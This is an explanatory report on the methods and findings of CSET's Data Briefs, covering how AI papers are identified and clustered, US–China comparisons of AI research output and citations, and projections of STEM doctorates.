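# CSET Data Briefs: measuring AI research, talent and investment

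## What are the Data Briefs, and how are their numbers made?

CSET Data Briefs are short quantitative studies of artificial intelligence (AI) and other emerging technologies. Each starts from one dataset, or one question that data can answer, and gives policymakers figures they can use, showing, for instance, what share of the world's AI papers has a Chinese author or where in the United States AI companies raise money. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington think tank that is part of Georgetown University's Walsh School of Foreign Service, publishes them.

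CSET opened in January 2019 under Jason Matheny, who had earlier run the research agency of the US intelligence services. It has received more than $57 million in total from Open Philanthropy (a foundation that supports much of the work on AI risk), the Hewlett Foundation and a network of universities. Critics have objected to CSET's ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement close to Open Philanthropy. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) lists two donors of $1 million or more, Craig Falls and Google's charitable arm, Google.org. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and the Hewlett Foundation each gave between $100,000 and $1 million, while Apple, the defense contractor Leidos and the chipmaker NVIDIA gave less. The 2025 list does not include Open Philanthropy.

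CSET has used the Data Brief label since at least May 2020, when, according to its *Reports* catalogue, Justin Olander and Melissa Flagg published *AI Hubs in the United States*, which maps where AI talent and investment are concentrated. A year later, CSET used the label for a comparison of media coverage of AI with job postings and for a study of a Chinese industry alliance. The newest brief in the catalogue is *How Global Talent Pathways Shape U.S. STEM Award Achievement*, by Adrian Thinnyun, Kelly Beavan and Zachary Arnold, from September 2026. According to CSET's summary, it covers 550 winners of major science and technology prizes and examines how the foreign-born U.S. winners first came to the country.

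Data Briefs are easy to confuse with two other CSET formats, Data Snapshots and issue briefs. Data Snapshots are shorter and often come in series. CSET describes them as "quick analyses" of its data holdings, and published one on AI patents in January 2026. Issue briefs usually take up a policy problem and draw on whatever evidence helps. The Data Brief label is a guide to a report's length and style, but a poor guide to its method. An April 2020 issue brief on how many foreign PhD graduates intend to stay in the United States is as statistical as any Data Brief. *Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends* (Probasco and Schoeberl, 2024) uses CSET's publication database but is labeled an issue brief on its cover. Some Data Briefs don't count papers at all. *The State of AI-Related Apprenticeships* (Koslosky and Feldgoise, 2025), for example, studies a training system for workers without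 degrees.

### One paper enters the database

The briefs that count research share a method, which is easiest to understand by following a single paper through it. "Guarantees for Greedy Maximization of Non-submodular Functions with Applications" is a useful example because the system gets it wrong. The paper appeared in 2017 at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main venues. It is ordinary machine-learning theory, about how close a simple step-by-step search comes to the best possible answer.

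The paper first enters the Merged Academic Corpus, CSET's combined database of scholarly publications, which older briefs call the "merged corpus". CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes the center's datasets and interactive tools, maintains it. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the corpus holds more than 280 million articles from five sources: The Lens, a commercial database; OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, two large open databases; arXiv, where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication; and Papers with Code, a site for machine-learning work.

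The list of sources has changed considerably. *Identifying AI Research* (Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham, July 2023), a Data Brief on method, still listed the commercial databases Dimensions and Web of Science, Microsoft's now defunct academic index, and China National Knowledge Infrastructure (CNKI), the main database of Chinese-language scholarship. ETO has since lost access to many China-based journals. Briefs from 2021 and 2026 therefore count publications from different sets of sources, even though the library has kept its name.

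The next step is to remove duplicates, because a conference paper often exists as a preprint too, and several sources may carry both versions. Software removes accents, punctuation, numbers and spaces from titles and abstracts, then compares what remains. Two records count as one article if they match on two of four items: title, abstract, reference list, and DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign. A match on one of the four is enough if the year or the authors' last names also match. Software also converts each record's title and abstract into a short digital fingerprint, and two records count as one article if their fingerprints differ in at most two places and their years match. Records whose title, abstract or DOI appears more than ten times are excluded from matching, because they tend to be short or generic and cause false matches. ETO tested variants of these rules on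 pairs of records that people had already checked.

Under these rules, a preprint of the ICML paper and its conference version would be merged because their titles and authors' last names match, even if their abstracts differed. The merged record takes the earliest year listed for any version, so a July conference paper with a preprint from the previous December is counted in the previous year.

Some of the gaps in the data matter more than the duplicates. About half the articles in the corpus have no abstract, a fifth have no author data, and 28 percent of distinct author organizations have no country listed. National totals leave out any paper with no known country. ETO also warns that data for the latest two years may be materially incomplete, so a dip at the end of a chart may only reflect a delay in the data.

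Licenses prevent CSET from publishing the corpus, but outsiders can check part of the work because CSET has released its AI labels for English-language papers in OpenAlex.

### Is it AI?

There is no agreed test for whether a paper is about AI. ETO's *New features* acknowledges that experts could sort a few dozen papers by hand, but not millions. A keyword search becomes outdated when researchers change their vocabulary. In *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text*, Dunham, Melot and Murdick (2020) instead used a definition that the field already maintains through arXiv, where researchers choose subject tags for their papers and editors review the choice. They counted a paper as AI if it was tagged as artificial intelligence, language, computer vision, machine learning, multiagent systems or robotics. This gave them 107,380 examples among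 roughly 1.06 million arXiv papers from 2010 to 2019.

They then trained an AI classifier, a model that predicts from a paper's title and abstract whether it counts as AI research. They built it on SciBERT, a language model already trained on a large body of scientific text. They used 80% of the arXiv papers for training, 10% for evaluation during development, and 10% for the final test.

The classifier reached a precision of 0.83, meaning that 83% of the papers it labeled AI really were AI, and a recall of 0.85, meaning that it found 85% of the real AI papers. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) and is low if either is low. The classifier's F1 was 0.84. CSET's own list of 100 keywords had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.43, so it missed more than half of the AI papers. The list did best on papers from 2019, the year CSET wrote it, and steadily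 worse on earlier ones.

The publisher Elsevier had tried to build a better list. Its team narrowed 800,000 candidate terms to 797 and asked outside specialists to agree on a representative set, but they could not. When Dunham and colleagues adapted Elsevier's method to arXiv, recall was only 0.49. This is a fairly strong argument for learning the definition from tags rather than from a committee, although it isn't evidence that the tags themselves are right. Someone who thinks that information retrieval or evolutionary computing belongs to AI would define the field differently, and Dunham and colleagues advise testing how much a result depends on that choice.

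By 2023 arXiv held 130 percent more papers with the relevant tags, and CSET retrained the classifier on a newer base model, SPECTER. Schoeberl and colleagues report 89 percent precision and 87 percent recall on a test set of 234,353 papers, of which 37,136 were AI. This means the classifier missed about 4,800 AI papers and wrongly included about 4,000 others. The two errors nearly cancel, so the total is close to correct even though one AI paper in eight is missing from it. The classifier is therefore more reliable for worldwide counts than for comparisons between countries or topics, since the missed papers and the wrongly included ones may come from different ones.

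These scores also come from arXiv papers, while CSET applies the classifier to publications from other sources. About 16 percent of the test papers were AI papers, but the classifier selected under 4 percent of the 72.6 million publications that Schoeberl and colleagues drew from the merged corpus. When AI papers are rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the papers selected. The arXiv scores imply that the classifier wrongly selects roughly 2 percent of non-AI papers. At that rate, it would wrongly select 1.2 million of some 60 million English-language papers, which is close to half of everything it selected. The true number is unknown but probably much lower, since a paper on medieval law is easier to reject than a statistics preprint. Schoeberl and colleagues could not calculate precision or recall for the whole corpus because no one has labeled it.

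A later experiment suggests that the arXiv training could be improved. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained another classifier on labels from OpenAI's GPT chatbot models. It reached 82 percent accuracy, nine percentage points above the arXiv-trained classifier.

Schoeberl and colleagues ran the classifier over 88,305 papers from 13 leading AI conferences, and it identified 81 percent of them as AI research. It missed the ICML paper on greedy maximization, perhaps because that paper uses the language of mathematical optimization. Some of the other misses seem to be correct exclusions, such as a study of Silk Road, an anonymous online marketplace, from a World Wide Web conference on the list. Counting such papers as misses makes the 81 percent figure slightly too low as a measure of the classifier's performance, but the figure is also inflated because many of the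 conference papers were in the training data.

### Four definitions, four sets of papers

*Identifying AI Research* is the most useful of the methodological briefs because it compares the classifier with three alternatives on the same publications. The keyword search used 104 English and 35 Chinese terms. The field-label method used a model that compares a paper's text with field descriptions drawn largely from Wikipedia, and it counted a paper as AI if artificial intelligence or machine learning was among the paper's three best-fitting subfields. The cluster method accepted every paper in a group where most papers appeared to be AI research.

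| Method | Papers selected as AI | With a US author | With a Chinese author | Recall, top-conference papers | F1, arXiv papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 2.49 million | 13% | 44% | 50% | 69% |
| Field labels | 2.72 million | 13% | 41% | 44% | 71% |
| AI classifier | 2.71 million | 14% | 38% | 81% | 88% |
| Research clusters | 1.73 million | 13% | 35% | 76% | 80% |

Field labels and the classifier give almost the same total, but they share just 56 percent of their papers. Of the 5 million publications that at least one of the four methods counted as AI, 2.6 million were counted by at least two and only about 595,000, or 12 percent, by all four.

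The Chinese share is nine points higher with the keyword search than with the classifier, while the American share is almost the same. The keyword search finds about 3.4 papers with a Chinese author for each one with an American author, and the classifier finds about 2.7. Part of this difference comes from language, because the classifier works only on English text, while the keyword search also finds papers that exist only in Chinese. But 96 percent of the keyword results have some English text, so Chinese-only papers cannot account for the whole difference.

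Schoeberl and colleagues recommend the classifier for English text and keywords for Chinese, "favoring performance over methodological consistency". A comparison of the two countries then rests on two definitions of AI. Schoeberl and colleagues also did not test the Chinese keywords, which is a serious gap given that the English list missed half of the top conference papers.

The classifier's labels feed the Country Activity Tracker, ETO's tool and dataset of AI publications, patents and private investment by country. For papers, the basic step is to assign a country based on an author's organization, according to Baselight's *Country Activity Tracker* page, which hosts a third-party copy of the 2023 data. The comparison of the United States and China covers how to split a paper with authors in several countries.

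### From papers to clusters

A classifier can only sort papers under headings that someone chose in advance. To find other groupings, CSET uses research clusters, which it displays in an interactive tool called the Map of Science. CSET introduced the first version, which relied on citations alone, through *Creating a Map of Science and Measuring the Role of AI in it*, one of its Data Snapshots from June 2021. An algorithm grouped papers that cited one another unusually often. By 2023 the Map had more than 120,000 clusters.

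The cluster method can count the ICML paper as AI even if the classifier rejected its abstract. It does so when the paper is grouped with papers that it cites and that cite it, and most of those are about AI. But the method leaves out an AI paper in a cluster about, say, crop yields, which is one reason why it selects a million fewer papers than the classifier.

ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science* explains that clusters based on citations alone could group articles on wildly different subjects simply because one cited another. ETO rebuilt the Map in December 2025, and its *Documentation* of the clusters describes the new procedure. A language model converts each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar numbers, even across languages. ETO links papers whose numbers are close, adds the citation links, and runs the Leiden algorithm on the combined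 network. The algorithm looks for the division with the highest modularity, a measure of how far the links inside groups exceed what chance would produce.

The algorithm is also partly random, so different runs can put the same paper in different clusters. ETO deals with this by setting aside papers that carry little information and links that change the result from run to run. A paper stays in if it is more than four years old and cites at least ten others, or if it is more than 1,000 days old, cites at least one paper and has been cited at least once. A 2017 conference paper with an ordinary reference list meets these criteria. After the final run, ETO dissolves clusters of fewer than 50 papers and moves their papers to the closest remaining cluster. It then assigns the papers it had set aside in the same way. The rebuild produced about 92,000 clusters.

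Old and new clusters do not correspond, so a reader cannot compare the number of clusters China led in a 2021 brief with the figure for 2026 and call the difference a trend. The drop from 120,000 to 92,000 clusters likewise reflects a change in method, not a change in science. A fair comparison would apply one clustering to the papers from both periods. The definition of an "AI cluster" has also changed. Schoeberl and colleagues required a majority of AI papers, while ETO's *Documentation* of the Map gives a default threshold of 10 percent, counting only the last five years. ETO calls the Map a snapshot and advises against using it to explain how a field developed. The Map does include some forecasts, flagging the clusters, about 5 percent of the total, that a model predicts will grow by at least 8 percent a year for three years.

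### What a cluster can reveal

A 2023 brief on trustworthy AI shows what clusters are for. Governments and companies had been using terms such as "explainability" (whether a person can understand why a system produced its output) and "reliability" for the qualities they wanted in AI systems. CSET started from earlier work on these terms and identified 18 clusters of research that contribute to trustworthy AI. Research areas were forming around explainability but not around reliability, which researchers appeared to accept as a measure and apply broadly.

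The difference comes from how clusters form. People who develop methods of explanation cite each other, so their papers cluster together. A paper on how reliably a vision system works cites other vision papers, so it falls into a vision cluster. A search of the Map for a reliability cluster would therefore miss this work even if thousands of papers measured reliability, and a funder would be wrong to conclude from the missing cluster that the topic was neglected. The 18 clusters also come from an earlier version of the Map that used only citations. Adding text similarity could group some of the scattered work together, or separate papers that citations had joined.

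ETO has since built a classifier for AI safety as well. Its staff wrote a definition of the field, which includes robustness, unwanted bias, explainability and value alignment, and labeled 2,806 articles by hand. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of them, and the two sets of labels agreed 75 percent of the time, which is low given that specialists did the labeling. The resulting model has a precision of 73 percent and a recall of 80 percent. To count as AI safety, a paper must also pass the general AI classifier. If the two classifiers make independent mistakes, together they find around 70 percent of the relevant papers. Totals for AI safety research are therefore much less reliable than totals for AI.

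### Language models take over some of the work

The newer tools rely less on hand labels. CSET's December 2024 Data Brief, *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, added topics such as large language models and chip design to the corpus. For these topics, ETO uses Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to summarize each paper in one sentence and then, with a second prompt, to classify the summary. This greatly reduces hand labeling, but each topic's definition then depends partly on a prompt and partly on a commercial model.

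Project ATLAS, which CSET presented as its newest initiative at the start of 2026, extends this approach. According to CSET's *Data* page, it uses language models to extract metadata from research, identify emerging areas, and develop the Map of Science and a companion Map of Patents. The Map of Patents already has about 116,000 clusters, which ETO builds from citations, text and official classification codes. *Creating ATLAS*, a CSET roundtable report from September 2026, collects expert views on how best to connect patents with papers, which is still under discussion.

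Since April 2026, each research cluster has also had a title and a summary, which a newer Gemini model writes from the cluster's main fields, its keywords and the titles of its ten most central papers. Google.org supported this work. A second prompt rewords the summary in neutral terms, and ETO checks a subset of clusters by hand for invented content. The summaries make the Map far easier to browse, but a wrong one misdescribes a whole cluster, usually hundreds of papers, while a wrong label from the classifier misplaces only one paper.

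## Do the briefs show the United States or China ahead in AI research?

China publishes far more AI papers than the United States, but American papers receive more citations on average. The leader among the most influential papers is less clear, and some CSET publications put the United States ahead while others put China ahead.

"Chinese" and "American" here refer to where an author works, not to nationality. Under the rules in ETO's *Country AI Activity Metrics*, a researcher from Shanghai who works at Stanford adds to the American total.

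### Level in 2019, or 20 points apart

*Comparing U.S. and Chinese Contributions to High-Impact AI Research*, the main Data Brief on this question, tests a common claim that China produces many AI papers but few important ones. It measures importance in two ways for the years 2010 to 2019, by whether a paper was in the top 5 percent by citations and by whether it appeared at one of 13 top AI conferences. The citation measure includes preprints because private labs often announce results that way. One OpenAI preprint, "Deep Double Descent", ranked in the highest percentile of all computer science papers from 2019.

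China produced half as many papers in the top 5 percent by citations as the United States in 2010, and an equal number in 2019. The United States still led at the conferences in 2019, with 51 percent of papers to China's 31 percent, though China's share had risen from 13 percent in 2010 while the US share had slipped from 55 percent. Conference reviewers choose papers before anyone knows what will come of them, while citations accumulate later and come from anyone who publishes, including people doing routine applied work. Both measures contradict the claim that China produces only quantity, but only citations support the view that the two countries are equal.

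Joint US-Chinese papers made up 24 percent of each country's highly cited AI papers in 2019. Because the same joint papers count toward both totals, the equal percentages mean that the two countries published about the same number of highly cited papers, which fits the finding of parity. Together, the two countries published about 65 percent of the world's highly cited AI research.

The United States and China were strong in different topics. China's top papers were concentrated in general-purpose computer vision and in uses of AI in surveillance and industry. The United States was strong in new deep-learning methods, such as transformers (the design behind today's language models) and deep reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error. It also had a disproportionate share of its top papers in AI ethics and safety.

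### Other cuts, other leaders

The choice of the top 5 percent affects the comparison because a country with many papers but a lower average citation count will usually do better under a loose cutoff than a strict one. *China May Overtake US in AI Research*, an analysis by the Allen Institute for AI, shows this effect. It extends recent trends in a straight line, and the two countries draw level five years later under the strict cutoff than under the loose one.

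The definition of AI can matter just as much. In June 2020, CSET's *AI Definitions Affect Policymaking* compared the two countries' shares of the top 1 percent of papers under several definitions. China passed the United States in computer vision in 2017, then in AI as a whole, and then in robotics in 2019. It did not pass the United States in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language. Ai2 had projected that China would pass the United States in the top 1 percent of papers in 2025.

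In a 2023 article on best practices for measuring research, CSET replaced the earlier brief's research clusters with its AI classifier and loosened the cutoff to the top 10 percent. By this measure, China led from 2016. ETO's *The state of global AI research* also used a 10 percent cutoff but put the United States first.

| Source | Papers compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ai2 | Top 10%, to 2018 | US 29%, China 26.5% in 2018; crossover projected for 2020 |
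| Ai2 | Top 1%, to 2018 | Crossover projected for 2025 |
| CSET, AI definitions | Top 1% | Crossover between 2017 and 2019 |
| CSET, high-impact brief | Top 5%, 2010–2019 | Level in 2019 |
| CSET, best practices | Top 10%, 2010–2021 | China ahead from 2016 |
| ETO, state of AI research | Top 10% | US 36%, China 31% |

The last two rows are the hardest to reconcile, since they come from the same organization and use the same cutoff. Different years probably don't explain the conflict, because OODA Loop, a news site, reported ETO figures on AI research for 2017 to 2022, and the best-practices article mostly shows China ahead in those years.

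A more likely explanation is that the two analyses ranked papers against different groups. ETO took the most cited tenth of AI papers in each year. In the best-practices article, CSET ranked papers within their subject fields. If AI papers attract more citations than the rest of computer science, more than a tenth of them would rank in the top tenth of their field. That looser cutoff would favor the country with more papers. Changes in the underlying data may also have contributed. Without a test that changes one thing at a time, nobody can say how much each difference mattered.

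### One paper, two countries

Another choice is how to credit joint work. Suppose a paper has three authors in China and one in the United States. Full counting gives each country one whole paper. Fractional counting gives China 0.75 of a paper and the United States 0.25.

CSET uses full counting on the grounds that nobody can tell how much each author contributed. This is a fair objection to the 0.75, since the single American may have had the main idea. But full counting also makes national totals add up to more than the number of papers, and it credits a country with a whole paper even when its researchers played a minor role. It measures how much research a country takes part in, which is useful to know but different from how much research it produces.

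In CSET's update, joint US-Chinese work made up 28 percent of highly cited American AI papers in 2021 but only about 17 percent of Chinese ones. That implies about 165 Chinese papers for every 100 American ones, with 28 joint papers included in both totals. Without the joint papers, the totals are 72 American and about 137 Chinese, and China's lead grows from roughly 1.6 to 1 to 1.9 to 1. Full counting therefore made the two countries look closer than they would have if joint papers had been excluded.

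Joint work also tends to attract more citations. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33 percent of China's international collaborations were in the top 10 percent by citations, compared with 10 percent of its other papers. Still, CSET found that much of China's gain on the United States in highly cited AI papers came from papers without international collaborators.

### How finely to divide the field

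A June 2021 brief that used the Map of Science found that the leading country can change with the level of detail. In the best-practices article's example, a country that leads in computer science may not lead in machine learning, a specific field within it.

Which country leads depends on the field. In 2026, ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reported on English-language papers from 2019 to 2024. In autonomy, which covers self-driving vehicles and systems of cooperating machines, 19 percent of papers had Chinese authors and 18 percent had American ones. In medical AI, a much larger field with nearly 200,000 papers, the United States led by 21 percent to 15, although China has a clear lead in AI overall.

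The best-known disagreement of this kind is between CSET and the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank in Canberra whose Critical Technology Tracker ranks countries by their highly cited research. Both looked at the top 10 percent of papers from 2018 to 2022. CSET compared the results and listed four differences in method:

- ASPI took its papers from Web of Science, a commercial database. CSET used its merged corpus, which then included Chinese-language research.
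- ASPI found relevant papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords. CSET used field labels that a model assigns to each paper.
- ASPI used fractional counting, and CSET used full counting.
- ASPI ranked citations among the papers that its keyword searches had found. CSET ranked them within subject fields.

ASPI put China ahead in machine learning and found the two countries about level in natural language processing. CSET put the United States ahead in both, even though its count for AI as a whole had China ahead.

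The first item on the list might suggest the opposite result, since CSET's corpus had the extra Chinese papers. Either the other three differences outweighed this one, or the extra papers drew too few citations to matter. CSET's comparison doesn't separate the four effects, so it is better evidence that method affects the result than that either organization is right. It is still uncertain which country led in machine learning in those years.

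### The missing Chinese journals

Most Western databases contain mainly English-language publications, so CSET included CNKI in its corpus to cover Chinese-language research. The Data Brief *Counting AI Research* presents publication trends with and without CNKI to show how much CNKI affects them. The brief counts papers but not citations.

Including CNKI raises China's paper count and its share of the world total, because nearly all the papers it adds have authors in China. The number of American papers barely changes, but the American share falls because the world total is larger. Both counts are valid for different purposes. Someone studying influence on world science might leave CNKI out, while someone estimating how much AI research China does would badly undercount without it.

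The current data no longer allow that choice. ETO says that earlier versions of the corpus covered China-based journals better, but that it and many other organizations outside China can no longer access those journals. ETO does not say when access ended. The loss is probably related to a Chinese rule on sending data abroad, which took effect in September 2022. CNKI cited that rule in its *Notice of Suspension of Partial Services* when it told institutional customers that they would lose part of their access from April 1, 2023.

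Some of that access later came back. East View, the Minneapolis company that supplied CNKI content to CSET, tracked the changes in its *Chinese regulatory actions impact map* (2023), which later listed theses, dissertations and conference proceedings as available again by April 2024. But the gap ETO describes is in journals, and access through a library login doesn't mean a research center can load the data into its own corpus.

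The corpus most likely lost CNKI as a source on November 22, 2023. CSET still listed CNKI in July 2023, and on November 22 ETO logged new data sources for the corpus and made a major update to the Country Activity Tracker. The date is uncertain because ETO's log doesn't mention CNKI and includes another change of sources in October 2025.

Users of the data could easily have missed the change. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025), a chart page built on the tracker, described the series in October as "English- and Chinese-language scholarly publications". The page still had that wording on April 17, 2026. By the end of the month, its *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence* (2026) said that the data covered only papers with an English title or abstract and warned that coverage of Chinese research was limited. ETO's log has no change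 of sources between those dates. The new wording corrected a description that had probably been out of date for some time, perhaps for more than two years.

ETO hasn't published a count of the Chinese papers lost when CNKI was removed from the corpus, but older and newer figures give a rough idea. In the July 2023 brief on methods, when the corpus still included CNKI, 38 percent of the papers the classifier identified as AI had a Chinese author and 14 percent had an American author. In ETO's current data for 2019 to 2024, China's share is 25 percent and the United States' is still 14 percent.

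The missing sources can't account for all of the drop in China's share from 38 percent to 25. If they did, the US share would have risen to about 17 percent, but it didn't change. The two counts cover different years, and ETO replaced other sources as well. Still, Chinese output was growing fast during this period, so a 13-point drop is hard to explain without the lost journals.

The classifier adds a second gap because it works only on English text. Many Chinese journals print an English abstract, so the classifier could count those papers while CNKI supplied them. The current figures omit both papers with no English text and papers that have English abstracts but appear only in Chinese databases, so they are best read as a minimum for China.

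### Are Chinese citations worth less?

Parity in highly cited papers means less if researchers in one country mostly cite each other. CSET's high-impact brief partly addressed this, finding that 35 percent of the citations to China's top AI papers came from outside China. The number of foreign citations had risen steadily, though American papers still had more of them. The other 65 percent came from within China, but a country that writes a large share of the world's papers will supply a large share of its own citations even if its researchers don't favor each other's work.

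Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay (2025), in *Paper tiger?*, worked out a way to allow for size. They studied 3.75 million articles that 461 leading English-language journals published from 2000 to 2021, across 20 fields of science. For each country they took the share of its citations that came from home and subtracted its share of the world's publications:

home bias = share of citations from home − share of world publications

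China received 57.2 percent of its citations from Chinese papers, while the United States received 37.1 percent of its citations from American papers. China's home bias was 42.3 points, compared with 15.9 points for the United States. China had the largest home bias of any country in 18 of the 20 fields. After Qiu and colleagues controlled for field, period, distance and language, China's home bias was still about 29 points higher than that of other countries.

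They then recalculated national totals, counting home citations only up to the level that a country's size would predict. Each of China's home citations counted as about a quarter of a citation. China fell from second place to fourth, behind the United States, Britain and Germany.

This is a serious problem for any ranking that treats all citations alike, though it applies less directly to AI. The study covers science in general and leaves out conferences, where much of the best AI research appears. It also combines two decades of data, and China was a much smaller scientific power in the first. A rough version of the same calculation for AI subtracts the 38 percent of AI papers with a Chinese author from the 65 percent of home citations in CSET's brief. That leaves 27 points, well below 42 but still substantial. The two percentages come from different sets of papers and years, so the result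 is only a guide.

Home bias does not prove that the citations are undeserved. Qiu and colleagues suggest that Chinese researchers may cite senior colleagues who influence grants and promotions, and they found that home citations in strongly biased countries were less likely to concern a related topic. But they did not test what causes the pattern, and some of it could be innocent, for example if Chinese groups work on problems that matter more in China. Some of the excess home citations should be discounted, but probably not all of them.

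CSET is more cautious about its numbers than many who use them. In its best-practices article, it warned that paper counts measure only one input to innovation and work worst where militaries or companies dominate, since they publish less. It described its national comparisons as "one piece of evidence to inform a much larger discussion" and said they should not be used as a single indicator of who is winning an AI race.

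### The newest counts

ETO's Research Almanac uses the same corpus as the Country Activity Tracker and now runs through 2024. For 2019 to 2024, ETO counts 459,932 English-language AI papers with a Chinese author and 261,681 with an American one. Over that period, annual output grew by 119 percent in China and 35 percent in the United States. American papers averaged 33.9 citations and Chinese papers 22.3. Multiplying the number of papers by average citations gives about 10.3 million citations for China and 8.9 million for the United States, so China leads in total citations, at least before adjusting for home bias.

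The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, uses a different database and classifier but also covers only English-language publications and uses full counting. It puts China's share of AI publications in 2024 at 17.8 percent and the United States' share at 7.3 percent, slightly below India's. China also led in citations, with 20.6 percent to the United States' 12.6 percent.

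The publication shares look low because 39 percent of the papers had no known country. Without those papers, China has about 29 percent and the United States about 12 percent, fairly close to ETO's figures. The report also shows the US share falling by three percentage points in one year. The share of papers with no known country jumped that same year, so missing records may account for much of the drop.

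China contributed to 33 of the year's 100 most cited AI papers in 2021 and 41 in 2024, though those papers can also have American authors. The United States keeps a clearer lead in building notable AI models, with 50 in 2025 to China's 30. Companies built more than 90 percent of such models worldwide, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the training code or dataset sizes of several of their largest models. A growing share of the most advanced American work is therefore missing from the databases CSET uses.

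## What do the briefs show about where AI talent is trained and where it goes?

Publication records show where researchers work but not where they trained, so CSET has also used degree records, government surveys and career histories. China now awards more doctorates in science and engineering than the United States, which relies heavily on foreign graduates, most of whom stay for years. Much of this evidence covers all of science and engineering, of which AI is only a small part.

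### How the doctorate projection works

Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021) projected in the Data Brief *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth* that in 2025 Chinese universities would award 77,179 doctorates in STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics) and American universities would award 39,959.

The Chinese figure starts from a real count of students. China's Ministry of Education publishes how many people begin a doctorate each year, and Zwetsloot and colleagues compared each year's graduates with the entrants of six years earlier. For the graduates of 2015 to 2019 the ratio averaged 0.928, and it never left the range from 0.92 to 0.94. They applied it to the 2019 intake:

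83,134 entrants × 0.928 ≈ 77,200 graduates in 2025

The ratio is not a completion rate. Chinese sources suggest that most doctoral students finish in three to five years, so many of the 2019 graduates must have started after 2013, in larger classes. This mismatch doesn't matter while intake grows steadily, but intake grew faster after 2016, rising by 39 percent in three years, and a six-year lag would place the resulting rise in graduates too late. Zwetsloot and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates may be conservative for this reason, though they note that rapid growth could hurt teaching and lower completion rates.

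The American projection is weaker because the US government publishes no comparable count of entrants. Zwetsloot and colleagues instead took the average growth in first-time enrollment from a survey of graduate departments, 2.85 percent a year, and applied it to the number of graduates in 2019:

33,759 × 1.0285⁶ ≈ 39,960

This curve is drawn from one starting point and one growth rate, so it can't reflect a bad year or a rebound, both of which the pandemic brought. According to *U.S. doctorate awards*, from the government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES), research doctorates in all fields rose from 52,194 in 2021 to 57,596 in 2022, the steepest one-year increase since the agency's survey began in 1957.

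The brief also claims that China would produce more than three times as many STEM doctorates as the United States if international students were left out of the American count. This assumes international students would keep earning 42 percent of American STEM doctorates, leaving 23,256 for domestic students in 2025. In China, international students made up only about 7 percent of doctoral enrollment in 2018.

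The brief has some evidence against the common objection that many of the Chinese degrees must be poor, though its data cover doctorates in all fields. In 2019, 43 percent of China's doctoral graduates came from its most elite group of universities and 79 percent from universities run by the central government. The centrally run universities accounted for about 65 percent of the growth in doctoral intake between 2015 and 2019, so the expansion did not come mainly from weak provincial universities. The evidence from jobs is less encouraging. A Peking University study found that about two-thirds of doctoral graduates in China's private sector did no research and development, though fewer than half of American PhD holders do such work either.

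### Which degrees count

In the brief's main count, China led the United States in 2019, by 49,498 to 33,759. The National Science Board, which oversees the US National Science Foundation (NSF), uses a wider category, "science and engineering" (S&E), which includes social science. By that count, the United States led by 43,398 to 41,890.

Counting social science narrows the gap a lot because the field is much more popular in the United States, but it doesn't decide the result on its own. The S&E count also treats medicine differently in the two countries. It includes 3,150 American doctorates in medical sciences and leaves out all 9,668 Chinese doctorates in medicine, because Chinese statistics don't separate research degrees from clinical ones. If medicine is either included for both countries or excluded for both, China leads.

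| Doctorates awarded in 2019 | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| STEM, with medicine | 33,759 | 49,498 |
| STEM, without medicine | 30,609 | 39,830 |
| S&E, with medicine for the US only | 43,398 | 41,890 |
| S&E, with medicine for both | 43,398 | 51,558 |
| S&E, without medicine for either | 40,248 | 41,890 |
| All fields | 73,052 | 62,578 |

Neither fix is perfect. Counting Chinese medicine includes some doctors who do little research, and dropping medicine altogether leaves China with a lead of only 4 percent. But the Chinese total is probably a little low, because China classifies political science and sociology as law, which the S&E count omits. The American lead in S&E in 2019 therefore comes mostly from differences in how the two countries classify fields.

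These figures cover all STEM doctorates, not just those in AI. Computer science accounted for 1,987 American doctorates in 2019, about 6 percent of the STEM total, and only some of those were about AI. The Chinese figures don't list computer science separately; it falls under engineering in China, according to NCSES's *Doctoral degrees awarded, by S&E field and selected country* (2026). The brief's figures therefore don't show whether China's lead in AI doctorates is larger or smaller than its lead in STEM.

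### Did the projection hold up?

China seems to have awarded more science and engineering doctorates than the United States, at least in 2022. NCSES's *Science and Engineering Indicators 2026* (2026) reports 53,000 in China in 2022 and 45,000 in the United States in 2023.

The brief's headline projection of 55,396 Chinese STEM doctorates for 2022 includes medicine, but the official count probably still leaves it out. If so, the right comparison is the brief's S&E projection of 45,153, and the real number was 17 percent higher. Taking roughly 2,000 economics doctorates out of the official count leaves about 51,000, which is below the headline projection. Adding the roughly 12,000 medical doctorates that the brief expected gives about 63,000, or 14 percent above it. A six-year lag would produce this kind of error if students finish sooner.

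The United States appears to have awarded slightly fewer S&E doctorates in 2023 than the brief projected. The projection was 47,401, about 5 percent above the official figure, although NCSES classifies some fields differently when it compares countries. The brief expected China to take the lead in S&E doctorates in 2023, and China seems to have done so by 2022.

Totals for all fields give a rougher check. Statista's *Number of graduates from master's and doctor's degree programs at public universities* gives 82,000 Chinese doctorates in 2022. If 79 percent were in STEM, as in 2019, about 65,000 were STEM doctorates, close to the 63,000 above. But a Chinese education official quoted by the Global Times gave 75,200 new doctoral graduates for 2023. At the same share, about 59,000 would be in STEM, just under the projected 60,387. The total is unlikely to have fallen in a year, because intake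 had been rising fast. The official was discussing how many graduates had found jobs by the end of August, so the lower figure may omit people who finished later in the year.

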